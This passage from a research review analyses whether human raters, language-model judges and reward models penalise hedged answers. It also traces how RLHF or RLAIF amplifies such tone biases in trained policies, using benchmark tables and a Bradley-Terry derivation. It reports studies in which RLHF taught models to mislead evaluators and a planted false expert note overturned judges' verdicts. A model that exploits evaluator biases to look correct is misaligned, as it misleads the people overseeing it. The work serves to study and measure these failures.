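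The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. If the 300 examples were split evenly, each hidden prompt had about 60, so the difference is roughly seven answers. The growth in the mismatch between the two sets of raters, from 5 points for uncertain answers to 22 for authoritative ones, is less likely to be chance. By a rough calculation, it is a little more than twice its standard error.

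The researchers also served as the experts. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, and nobody can hide an answer's tone from the person checking it. The uncertain prompt made refusals much more common. The main analysis excludes refusals, and including them left the conclusions much the same. But if the models refused the questions that were hardest for them, the remaining uncertain answers were to easier questions. That would help explain why the researchers found fewer errors in those answers, but not why crowdworkers found more.

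### Assertiveness and quality scores

The evidence that raters prefer assertive answers is weaker than the evidence that they trust such answers. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but the wording of the question probably inflated it. Raters had to say how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, even when it is modestly worded. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the word "persuasive". It is also unknown whether assertiveness affected perceived quality or the reverse.

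The average scores for each hidden prompt are more useful, because the researchers set the tone themselves. The authoritative prompt raised quality scores slightly. Even in this study, the uncertain prompt had a larger effect, lowering scores and producing the worst-rated answers of all. Some of that drop may have been deserved, because the uncertain prompt told the model to act as if it did not know the topic.

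Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same quality score, raters judged Meta's Llama 2 13B more assertive than the other models and Cohere's Command 52B less assertive. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that RLHF had raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

This is weak evidence because human preferences had shaped both models. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF on the model's own current answers, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The two models also differ in size and training data, and Llama 2 had a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. Llama 2 was more assertive, but its average quality score was lower, at 3.52 against 3.72 for Command 52B. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model came out as the most "humble". The researchers say that a proper test would start from equivalent base models.

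A later study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), came closer by testing human evaluators on a model's outputs before and after RLHF. After the model was trained with a task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. The outputs became more convincing but not more correct, as Hosking and colleagues had feared. But code has little tone, so assertive wording is unlikely to explain the rise on programming, and it may explain only some of the rise on question answering.

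### When people rely on an answer

Zhou and colleagues asked whether people act on what a model tells them. They showed 25 people in the United States the openings of 106 answers from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Palau?", and an opening, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The researchers picked the countries whose capitals players of an online trivia site found hardest, so most participants could judge only by the wording.

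Participants relied on weakened answers just under 10% of the time, and on plain and strengthened answers nearly 90% of the time. Rates for milder phrases fell in between, at 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". Many of the weakeners expressed doubt twice, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's", so the 10% figure applies to strong hedges.

The result doesn't show which answer people would choose in a preference dataset, because people may prefer an answer they rely on less. Someone who looks up a capital city after Marvin hedges may be grateful for the warning, and might label the hedged answer as better if asked to compare it with the assertive one.

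Further experiments suggest that people do benefit from accurate hedging. New participants played 50 rounds for points, gaining one for relying on a correct answer, losing one for relying on a wrong answer and getting nothing for looking it up. When Marvin was confident only if right and hesitant only if wrong, they made the correct choice 97% of the time. (The researchers had dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who were not trying, so the true figure is probably lower.)

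In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. They still averaged only 86% in later rounds, when Marvin's tone again matched its accuracy, while people who had instead seen five hesitant right answers recovered to 98%.

### Doubt and certainty in preference data

Zhou and colleagues counted how often strengtheners and weakeners appeared in the texts that raters chose and in those they rejected, across four datasets. These datasets had been used to train a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project.

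Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had expected. When one text in a pair had a strengthener and the other had a weakener, raters chose the weakened text 8% less often. They concluded that people have a bias against uncertainty but no bias in favour of certainty.

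The evidence that raters do not favour added certainty is stronger than the evidence that they especially penalise doubt. Strengtheners were not more common in the chosen texts, as they should have been if raters liked added certainty. But plain texts had the same 9% advantage over strengthened texts as over weakened ones, so the case for a special penalty on doubt depends mostly on the direct comparison between strengtheners and weakeners. The counts also do not account for quality. Models are less accurate when they hedge, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong. One of the four datasets also has "synthetic" in its name, so its labels may not reflect human choices.

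The researchers then tested the OpenAssistant reward model directly. They gave it questions about capital cities, with answers made up of nothing but an opening such as "I think it's", and averaged its scores over 183 question-answer pairs. The table sets these beside the human results from the Marvin study:

| Wording | How often people relied on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86.3% | 4.03 |
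| Strengthener | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Weakener | 9.5% | −1.86 |

The score drops more from the plain opening to the strengthened one (3.2) than from the strengthened one to the weakened one (2.7). Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps mean that the plain opening would beat the strengthened one 96% of the time, and the strengthened one would beat the weakened one 94% of the time. The reward model penalised both kinds of marker, although people in the Marvin study relied on strengthened statements as readily as on plain ones.

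The test covers only one reward model, which was trained to score full answers, so a bare "I'm certain it's" may have scored low partly because it is an odd answer. The test does not show how the model would score a long answer that contains one hedge.

Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. Before RLHF, the models used more weakeners than strengtheners. After RLHF, they used more strengtheners than weakeners, even though raters don't like strengtheners. The prompts help to explain this shift. They asked the model to express its level of certainty, which makes a plain answer hard to give, and strengtheners get a higher reward than weakeners. Without such a request, only about 5% of answers had any marker.

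Most answers still seem to be unhedged. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a rater who marks down hedging is responding to a real sign of error, though a weak one because the models hedged so rarely.

### Why the two papers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "assertive". Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues judged the tone of a whole answer, which can sound confident without words like "certainly". Zhou and colleagues searched for particular phrases. A rater would probably find a recipe that begins "Combine the berries, sugar and water" assertive, but a phrase search would class it as plain text. If plain text sounds confident, as the Marvin study indicates, then both papers found that people favour unhedged answers over hedged ones.

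The two papers also measured different behaviour. Hosking and colleagues' clearest result is about spotting errors, and a rater can miss errors in a confident answer without liking it any better. Raters cannot mark an answer down for errors they miss, so assertive wording can still skew preference labels in the answer's favour, even when raters do not prefer that wording.

Results differ on whether extra assertiveness helps an answer that is already unhedged. The authoritative prompt halved the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported, compared with ordinary answers, and slightly raised quality scores. In the preference datasets, strengtheners gave answers no advantage. Neither result is conclusive, because the authoritative prompt changed the answers' content as well as their tone, and the marker counts compared texts of unequal quality.

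### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies support the penalty on doubt, with exceptions for some languages and kinds of conversation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the Marvin design with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who answered half the questions in English. Kaitlyn Zhou also led the original study, so this is not an independent replication. Participants relied on strengthened answers about 65% of the time on average, compared with 89% in the first study. They relied on plain answers more often than on strengthened ones.

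The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so the listener learns less from a hedge. In Japanese, 59% of the markers GPT-4o used were weakeners. A rater's penalty for "I think" therefore depends partly on how often people say it in that language, and a judge tested only in English could behave differently in other languages.

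People also discount hedged answers that are right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what an AI system told them. When the researchers placed hedges only on the system's wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In another condition, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty estimate, and about three in ten hedges landed on correct turns. Acceptance of those turns was 49%, against 87% without the hedge. None of the differences in this condition was statistically significant, so the size of the penalty on correct answers is uncertain.

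The best recent evidence on preference labels comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which examined seven datasets without deciding in advance which properties to look for. The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents this difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

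In Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, being definitive and unqualified raised it by 8 points. But in PRISM, a dataset in which people discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with language models, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points, and declining to express any personal opinion lowered it by 14. In a fourth dataset, Community Alignment, answers that made a firm recommendation were about as likely to win as answers that said it depended on the user's circumstances.

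Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so factual accuracy is less likely to explain these preferences than to explain the counts by Zhou and colleagues. However, the Anthropic dataset was one of the four that Zhou and colleagues used, so the 14-point penalty is a better analysis of some of the same data. The feature behind the penalty combines honest doubt with dodging the question, and raters have good reason to dislike dodging. The results are also only correlations.

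Results from human raters may not hold for AI judges. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), both reward models and language-model judges favour vague answers more than people do. An answer that lacks specifics can still be worded with any degree of confidence, so this finding does not measure the effect of assertiveness, but the gap is reason enough to test the judges' response to tone separately.

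## Do language-model judges favour assertive answers?

Language-model judges mark down answers that express doubt, and some do so heavily even when they are given the correct answer. It is less clear that they reward added certainty. In one experiment that varied doubt and certainty separately, phrases like "I am certain" usually counted against an answer, though less than hedges did. More accurate judges tended to react less to tone, with some striking exceptions.

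### Marking single answers

EMBER, the benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, has two parts. The larger part contains 2,000 question-answering items from the public datasets Natural Questions and TriviaQA. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote the answers, and people had already marked each one correct or incorrect. Every answer comes in a plain, a strengthened and a weakened version. The judge receives a reference answer with each version and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether that version is correct. It can do this by comparing the two texts, without knowledge of the subject.

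The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge accepted:

| Judge | Plain | Strengthener added | Weakener added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedging lowered acceptance for all five judges. Llama-3-8B lost 47.2 points and rejected more than half of the correct answers, while GPT-4o lost 19.0. The paper's main results list a rise of 2.0 points for GPT-4-turbo, and the EMBER researchers describe that judge as an exception that prefers answers with markers. The rise looks like a misprint, because the weighted average of the appendix's separate results for the two datasets falls by 3.2 points. The columns for correct and incorrect answers seem to be swapped in the main results, so the table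 above uses the appendix figures for GPT-4-turbo.

Strengtheners also lowered acceptance, by 0.3 to 4.9 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they lowered it almost as much as weakeners did, so that judge seems to have penalised markers in general more than doubt in particular.

Hedging also made most judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's 156 wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. It also rejected more correct answers when they were hedged, so the increase did not reflect better error detection. Strengtheners raised its rejection rate for wrong answers to 61.6%, whereas a bias towards assertive wording would have lowered it.

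The EMBER researchers conclude that larger models are more robust, but the results for single answers only weakly support this. Llama-3-70B lost 3.0 points on hedged correct answers, far less than GPT-4o, which the researchers rank among the most powerful models of the time. The penalty also depended on which system wrote the answer. GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on GPT-4's correct answers but only 6.6 on Bing's, although the hedging markers came from the same list.

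### Choosing between two answers

EMBER's other part is closer to how RLAIF produces preference labels. It has 823 instructions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, both written by GPT-4o. The judge has to pick the correct answer without a reference answer and cannot declare a tie.

This table shows how often each judge picked the right answer, averaged over both orders. Where a column names a marker on only one answer, the other answer is plain:

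| Judge | Both plain | Right answer strengthened | Right answer hedged | Wrong answer strengthened | Wrong answer hedged | Right hedged, wrong strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 81.7% | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 88.8% |
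| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 90.3% |

Hedging the right answer lowered the judges' accuracy by 5.0 to 30.2 points and left Llama-3-8B below chance. Adding a strengthener to the right answer lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.6 points. All five judges ranked plain statements first, strengthened ones second and hedged ones last.

Every judge was more likely to choose a hedged right answer when the wrong answer had a strengthener than when the wrong answer was plain (last column versus third). This is the clearest evidence against a reward for certainty, because if "undoubtedly" had made the wrong answer more attractive, judges would have chosen the hedged right answer less often.

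*Faithful or Fabricated?* found that judges rewarded raised confidence, whereas EMBER found that they didn't reward explicit markers of certainty. The way each test adds confidence may explain the conflict. EMBER inserts stock phrases such as "Confidence level: high" into finished answers, and a judge might like a confident tone but dislike a clumsy sentence. EMBER's result therefore doesn't show how judges would respond to an answer that sounds assured throughout.

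Hedging seems to have little effect on GPT-4o's choices in these pairs, partly because the pairs were easy for it. When both answers were plain, it chose the right one about 14 times for every mistake. When the right answer was hedged, that fell to about 7.5 times, so the hedge nearly halved the odds of a correct choice. If a hedge had the same effect on the odds between two equally good answers, the hedged one would win only about 35% of the time. This is a rough extrapolation from averages, but it suggests that tone changes labels most often in close comparisons.

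The researchers had Llama-3-70B judge closer comparisons, between answers from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both, one or neither of the answers could be correct. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons without markers, but 22.8% when the researchers added weakeners only to its answers.

That loss of 35.8 points is more than twice what the same judge lost when the right answer in an EMBER pair was hedged. However, the test hedged all of the stronger model's answers, and models hedge far less often unprompted. If only a tenth of the answers were hedged, and that tenth was typical of the rest, the stronger model would lose about 3.6 points and still win 55% of the comparisons. A developer would probably not notice the bias in a ranking of models, but training on the labels would still discourage every hedge.

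### Human judges with the same reference answers

Nine people also did the single-answer task on 100 randomly drawn items. Three graded the plain versions, three the strengthened ones and three the weakened ones. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, so the markers made almost no difference.

Hosking and colleagues found that tone affected earlier human raters' quality scores, and Kaitlyn Zhou's team found that it affected reliance. Those raters had no reference answer to compare with, which probably explains the difference, since tone adds nothing when a rater can see the solution.

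The tasks also required different judgements. Someone can accept that "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" is correct and still prefer an answer without the hedge.

The language-model judges had the same reference answers, but hedging still sharply lowered the accuracy of two of the five. Over all 2,000 items, right and wrong answers together, GPT-4o fell from 89.6% to 79.7% and Llama-3-8B from 88.0% to 61.8%. Both clearly differed from the people. The other three judges lost between 1.1 and 2.5 points. The human sample is too small to show that people are steadier than those three, because with 300 judgements per version, a gap of up to about five points could be chance.

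There is also weak evidence that hedges made the task harder for people. The three people who marked the hedged answers agreed with each other less (average kappa 0.68) than the three who marked the plain ones (0.79). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But the two groups were different people, so those who marked the hedged answers may simply have been less consistent.

The researchers did not run a human comparison for the pairs, because people's own knowledge of the subjects would have affected the results. The finding that people ignore hedges therefore applies only to checking an answer against a solution. A preference label usually records a choice between two answers without a solution to check them against, and in that setting the evidence suggests that human raters penalise expressions of doubt.

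### A wider range of judges

JudgeBiasBench tested 18 judges on its 351 assertiveness pairs. Zhou, Huang and colleagues drew the original pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public collection of human preference labels, and excluded pairs whose worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They then rewrote the pairs to make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. In one example, a user asks, "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, and the worse one gives "undoubtedly" 666.

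The table gives each judge's bias sensitivity rate, meaning how many of its correct verdicts the rewrite overturned:

| Type of judge | Bias sensitivity rate for assertiveness |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.9%, Kimi K2 9.0%, o4-mini 10.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.6%, Qwen3-8B 17.7%, Qwen2.5-7B 23.3%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 35.3% |
| Models fine-tuned for judging | JudgeLM-7B 26.3%, Selene-1-Mini 43.8%, Auto-J-13B 45.5%, Prometheus-7B 68.4% |
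| Reward models | Skywork V2 (Llama) 6.3%, Skywork V2 (Qwen3) 7.0%, Llama-3.1-Tulu 18.6%, Llama-3.1-Base 20.6%, Llama-3.1-Instruct 20.7%, Skywork v0.2 21.6%, GRM-Llama3 28.1% |

The range is wide, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to evaluate other models, reversed about two in three of its correct verdicts. Accuracy on ordinary pairs gave limited protection. The Llama-3.1-Instruct reward model and Skywork V2 (Llama) had similar accuracy on the original pairs (84.1% and 86.0%), but their sensitivity rates were 20.7% and 6.3%.

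The lowest rates for general-purpose models may be mostly noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed about 18 of 306 verdicts (5.9%), and the team did not send the same prompt twice to see how many verdicts would change anyway. Over all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so much of the movement cancelled out. Prometheus-7B changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, a difference that chance cannot explain. The team did not publish these counts for assertiveness alone. Reward models are less affected by this noise because they normally give the same text the same score.

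The rewrites changed both answers at once, so a judge could reverse its verdict because it rewards confidence or because it penalises hedging, and the balance may differ from pair to pair. In the "2 plus 2" example, the better answer has no hedge, so a judge that chose 666 would have been responding to the added certainty. In a pair where the rewrite made the better answer tentative, a judge could make the same mistake because it penalises hedging.

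EMBER and JudgeBiasBench both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which allows a rough comparison. When EMBER's right answer had a hedge and the wrong one a strengthener, about 21% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts became wrong. In JudgeBiasBench the figure was 35.3%. Rewriting a whole answer, as JudgeBiasBench does, may sway a judge more than inserting a phrase. But the JudgeBiasBench pairs were also harder for GPT-3.5 Turbo before any rewriting (67.5% correct, against 77.3% in EMBER), and verdicts on harder pairs are easier to change.

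The rates may also be too low, because the 149 pairs the team filtered out may include some in which the new tone changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice. In others, Gemini's choice may have differed from the human label even before the tone was changed, so the size of any underestimate is unknown.

### Judges of 2026

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, an automated set of tests for twelve biases in language-model judges. Each test alters an answer or the judge's instructions, and for most biases the researchers count how many verdicts stay the same. Assertiveness is not one of the twelve. The closest tests are for emotional tone and invented citations. Fearful wording may make an answer sound less sure, and a citation may make it sound more sure, but both change much more than the level of certainty.

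Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own in October 2026, counting only changes beyond chance. They tested eight typed decision models, two of CALM's original judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the twelve tests isolates assertiveness, so the results do not show whether these models penalise an answer for including "I'm not sure".

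The results do show that wording still affects newer judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of a 2026 judge's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for the two older judges. The effects of emotional tone and invented citations had not weakened in the same way. Developers may have worked harder to reduce position bias because it is well known, though the study did not examine how the models were trained.

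Preferences can also reverse between model generations. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while the 2026 judges penalised them. A penalty on hedging measured in GPT-4o in 2024 may therefore have grown, shrunk or reversed in its successors. Only a new test that measures the effects of strengtheners and weakeners separately could show which.

Counting reversed verdicts can also miss much of the effect, but the probabilities from typed decision models show smaller shifts. In the tests of emotional tone, citations, position and claimed majorities, 19–24% of prompts moved the typical typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict, and about as many changed the verdict. When the same prompt was repeated, the probability typically moved by only 0.003.

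Such movements matter for RLAIF because a soft label passes the judge's probability on to the reward model. If a hedge lowers a judge's probability for an answer from 80% to 65%, the verdict switch rate is zero, but the labels still train the reward model to score hedges lower. JudgeBiasBench found similar movement in reward models. The score gap between the better and the worse answer, averaged over all applicable biases, shrank in all seven reward models. For GRM-Llama3 it fell from 3.77 to 2.06, which under the Bradley-Terry model lowers the chance that the better answer wins from 98% to 89%.

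### Where the habit might come from

Judges may have learned from human preference labels to rate hedged answers lower. Developers use such labels to train many of the models that later serve as judges, and human raters in several datasets chose hedged answers less often. The ranking in EMBER, with plain statements first and hedged ones last, also matches the scores that Kaitlyn Zhou's team obtained from the OpenAssistant reward model.

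Reward models provide the most direct evidence, because after pre-training and fine-tuning they learn from little besides preference labels. Skywork v0.2 and the newer Skywork V2 (Llama) both build on Llama 3.1 8B, but V2 learned from a larger and more carefully filtered set of preferences. Sensitivity to assertiveness was 21.6% for v0.2 and 6.3% for V2. This suggests that preference data can increase or reduce this sensitivity, although other parts of the training may have changed too.

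Three more of the reward models come from a single project and start from different versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, an instruction-tuned one and one that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Their rates were 20.6%, 20.7% and 18.6%, respectively. The reward model built on the base version was about as sensitive as the other two, which suggests that the sensitivity comes from the project's own preference data or from pre-training, rather than mainly from the starting model's earlier training on instructions and preferences.

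In EMBER's human comparison, people with reference answers ignored the hedges, but some judges did not. Those judges could still have inherited the penalty for hedging from human raters. A judge could learn to mark down doubt from raters who had no reference answers, then keep doing so in a task where hedging should not affect the verdict.

Training a model specifically to judge might make it more sensitive to bias. The JudgeBiasBench team suspect that such training encourages models to rely on superficial cues, and the four judges trained this way were among the more sensitive. But the evidence is mixed. Selene-1-Mini, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for judging, was less sensitive over all twelve biases than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (23.9% against 31.6%). Lukassen and colleagues found the reverse for one bias. When a prompt claimed that most people preferred the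 worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, while two typed decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%.

Another possibility is that judges rely on tone when they cannot check the facts. The results on the EMBER pairs fit this well. Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were the worst at picking the right answer when the answers were stated plainly, and they lost the most accuracy when the right answer was hedged. GPT-4o was the best at picking it and lost the least. Relying on tone would be reasonable with ordinary answers, since language models are wrong more often when they hedge, but it fails in EMBER because the researchers added hedges to both right and wrong answers.

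But ignorance cannot explain the results for single answers, where the judge had the solution. GPT-4o lost more there than in the pairs, 19.0 points against 5.0, although it needed less knowledge. (The tasks differ in other ways, so the two losses are not strictly comparable.)

More recent judges can also defer to a confident claim even after checking the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files to verify whether another AI system had completed its task. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then sided with the note.

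In a related task, Sonnet 4.6 had to identify which kinds of error another system had made, and the note had more effect the more certain it sounded, from "might" up to "definitely". EMBER did not find this reward for certainty. However, Brown and colleagues varied a message to the judge about the work, not the work itself. A judge may treat such a message partly as an instruction, and a note attributed to an expert had more effect than one attributed to another language model. The experiment shows that confident wording can influence a verdict even when the judge has access to the facts, but not that a confident answer would have the same influence as a confident note.

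A judge might also read a hedge as a refusal to answer. This is plausible for EMBER, where about 15% of the weakeners were "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "I don't know", which both sound like refusals even when an answer follows. Another 10% were "seems unlikely" or a warning that something may "not be entirely accurate", which can cast doubt on the claim itself. A judge that rejected every correct answer containing one of these four phrases, and ignored all other hedges, would reject roughly a quarter of the correct answers it had previously accepted.

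That would be more than enough to produce GPT-4o's loss of 19.0 points, though not Llama-3-8B's 47.2. It also cannot fully explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o's loss on Bing's answers was only a third as large with the same mix of phrases. The researchers did not report results for each phrase. If "it could be" caused as large a loss as "I don't know", this explanation would be much weaker. If nearly all the loss came from a few phrases that sound like refusals, much of the apparent bias against uncertainty would be a misunderstanding of what the answer says.

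Finally, judges may favour wording that resembles their own. Language models seldom use markers of certainty or doubt unless asked to, so a judge would usually write a plain answer itself. That would explain why strengtheners hurt as well as weakeners. In the EMBER pairs, GPT-4o lost 2.4 points when the right answer contained a strengthener and 5.0 when it contained a weakener. If the loss from strengtheners comes from unfamiliar or clumsy wording, and weakeners are equally so, about half of GPT-4o's penalty on hedging is unrelated to doubt. For Llama-3-8B, the share would be about a third.

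GPT-4o also wrote both answers in every pair and inserted the markers, so all versions may have been more familiar to it than to the other judges, which could explain some of its apparent robustness. In JudgeBiasBench, Gemini rewrote both answers in each pair but was not one of the 18 judges, so judges favouring their own style is less likely to have affected the results.

A neutral phrase of similar length would be a better control than a strengthener, because it would add words without adding certainty or doubt. Lukassen and colleagues used such a control in their test of identity labels. Telling the typed decision models that one of the assistants belonged to a particular social group typically changed 3% of verdicts beyond chance, while telling them it was a software engineer changed 4%.

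## Does the judge's preference reach the trained model?

A judge's preference against hedging probably does reach the trained model, but no published experiment appears to have traced the effect of assertive wording from AI labels to a policy's answers. The evidence comes from related cases. Reward models have learned from a few hundred labels to favor bold text and lists, and policies trained with those reward models have acquired the same preference. Researchers have also changed how much confidence a model expresses by changing its reward. Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong one.

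To affect the policy, the judge's preference has to pass from its verdicts into the labels, then into the reward model, and then into the policy. It can grow or shrink at each step.

### From verdicts to labels

Suppose a judge gives the assertive answer a probability of 60% in every pair of equally good answers. Soft labels preserve the 60%, but hard labels record a win for the assertive answer every time, which turns a slight preference into an absolute one. *RLCD* (2023) offers weak evidence that this happens in practice. Reward models trained on its hard labels produced more extreme preferences than those trained on soft RLAIF labels. The researchers think the type of label is the likely reason, but the two methods also produced their answer pairs differently.

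Clamping the labels, as Bai and colleagues did, keeps the score gap small. But even a small gap can have a large effect later, as the calculation below shows.

Some developers discard a pair if the judge's verdict changes when the two responses are shown in reverse order. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a project that kept 307 of 382 pairs after this filter. The filter mostly removes close comparisons, where tone probably matters most, but it keeps any pair in which tone affected the verdict more than order did.

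Ordinary answers rarely contain markers of certainty or doubt, so the judge's bias may affect very few labels, and the reward model might not learn it.

### From labels to the reward model

Very few labels can be enough to bias a reward model, at least for formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by an AI judge, GPT-4. They deleted the examples that contained bold text or lists, then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had one of these formats and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

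| Biased pairs added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.7%, the added pairs numbered only a few hundred, but they made the preference for formatting easy for a reward model to learn. The two answers in each pair differed only in format, and the formatted one was always preferred. In ordinary preference data, a hedged answer usually differs from the other answer in content too, and it is sometimes preferred. Hedging can also be worded in many ways, whereas bold text is always marked the same way.

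Reward models respond to confident wording, regardless of where they learned to do so. The OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues tested gave hedged openings the lowest scores, and all seven reward models in JudgeBiasBench reversed some correct verdicts when the tone changed.

The direct version of RLAIF by Lee and colleagues uses the judge's score as the reward instead of training a separate reward model, so any effect of tone on that score carries over in full. If a hedge lowers an answer's score by half a point on the judge's scale of 1 to 10, the reward falls by 0.11 on the rescaled range from −1 to 1.

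### How a small preference grows

Suppose the judge picks the assertive answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these labels gives assertive wording a bonus $b$ such that $\sigma(b) = 0.6$, so

$$b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and rescales. Let the reward be $q + b$ for an assertive answer and $q$ for any other, where $q$ is the reward for everything except tone. Adding up the probabilities of all the assertive answers and dividing by the total for the others cancels the rescaling constant. If $q$ is distributed in the same way in both groups, it cancels too, which leaves

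$$\text{new odds of assertive wording} = e^{b/\tau} \times \text{old odds} = 1.5^{1/\tau} \times \text{old odds}$$

With a penalty coefficient $\tau$ of 1, training multiplies the odds of assertive writing by 1.5. A model that wrote assertively half the time would then do so 60% of the time, matching the judge's own rate. With a coefficient of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which raises the assertive share from 50% to 98%.

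| Share of assertive answers before training | After, with τ = 1 | After, with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 7% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5.5% |

A penalty on hedging works the same way in reverse. If 5% of a model's answers contain a hedge and the judge picks the hedged answer 40% of the time at equal quality, a coefficient of 0.1 leaves a hedge in about one answer in 1,100. The model has almost stopped hedging, but a developer could easily miss the change because the share of hedged answers has fallen by less than five percentage points.

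The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned exactly the judge's preference, that the bonus is the same for every prompt, and that nobody rescales the rewards before training. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, which it often does not, and that assertive and other answers are equally good on average. If assertive answers were more often wrong and the reward model could detect the errors, the reward for correctness would counteract the bonus.

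Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that drops the assumption of equal quality. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\tau)$ over those answers, $m_0$ the average over the rest, and $Z$ the average over all of them. At the best policy, the share changes by

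$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

If we set $m_0$ to 1 in the example with a coefficient of 0.1, $m_1$ is 57.7 and $Z$ is 29.3. The share then rises by 0.25 × 56.7 / 29.3, or 48 points, from 50% to 98%.

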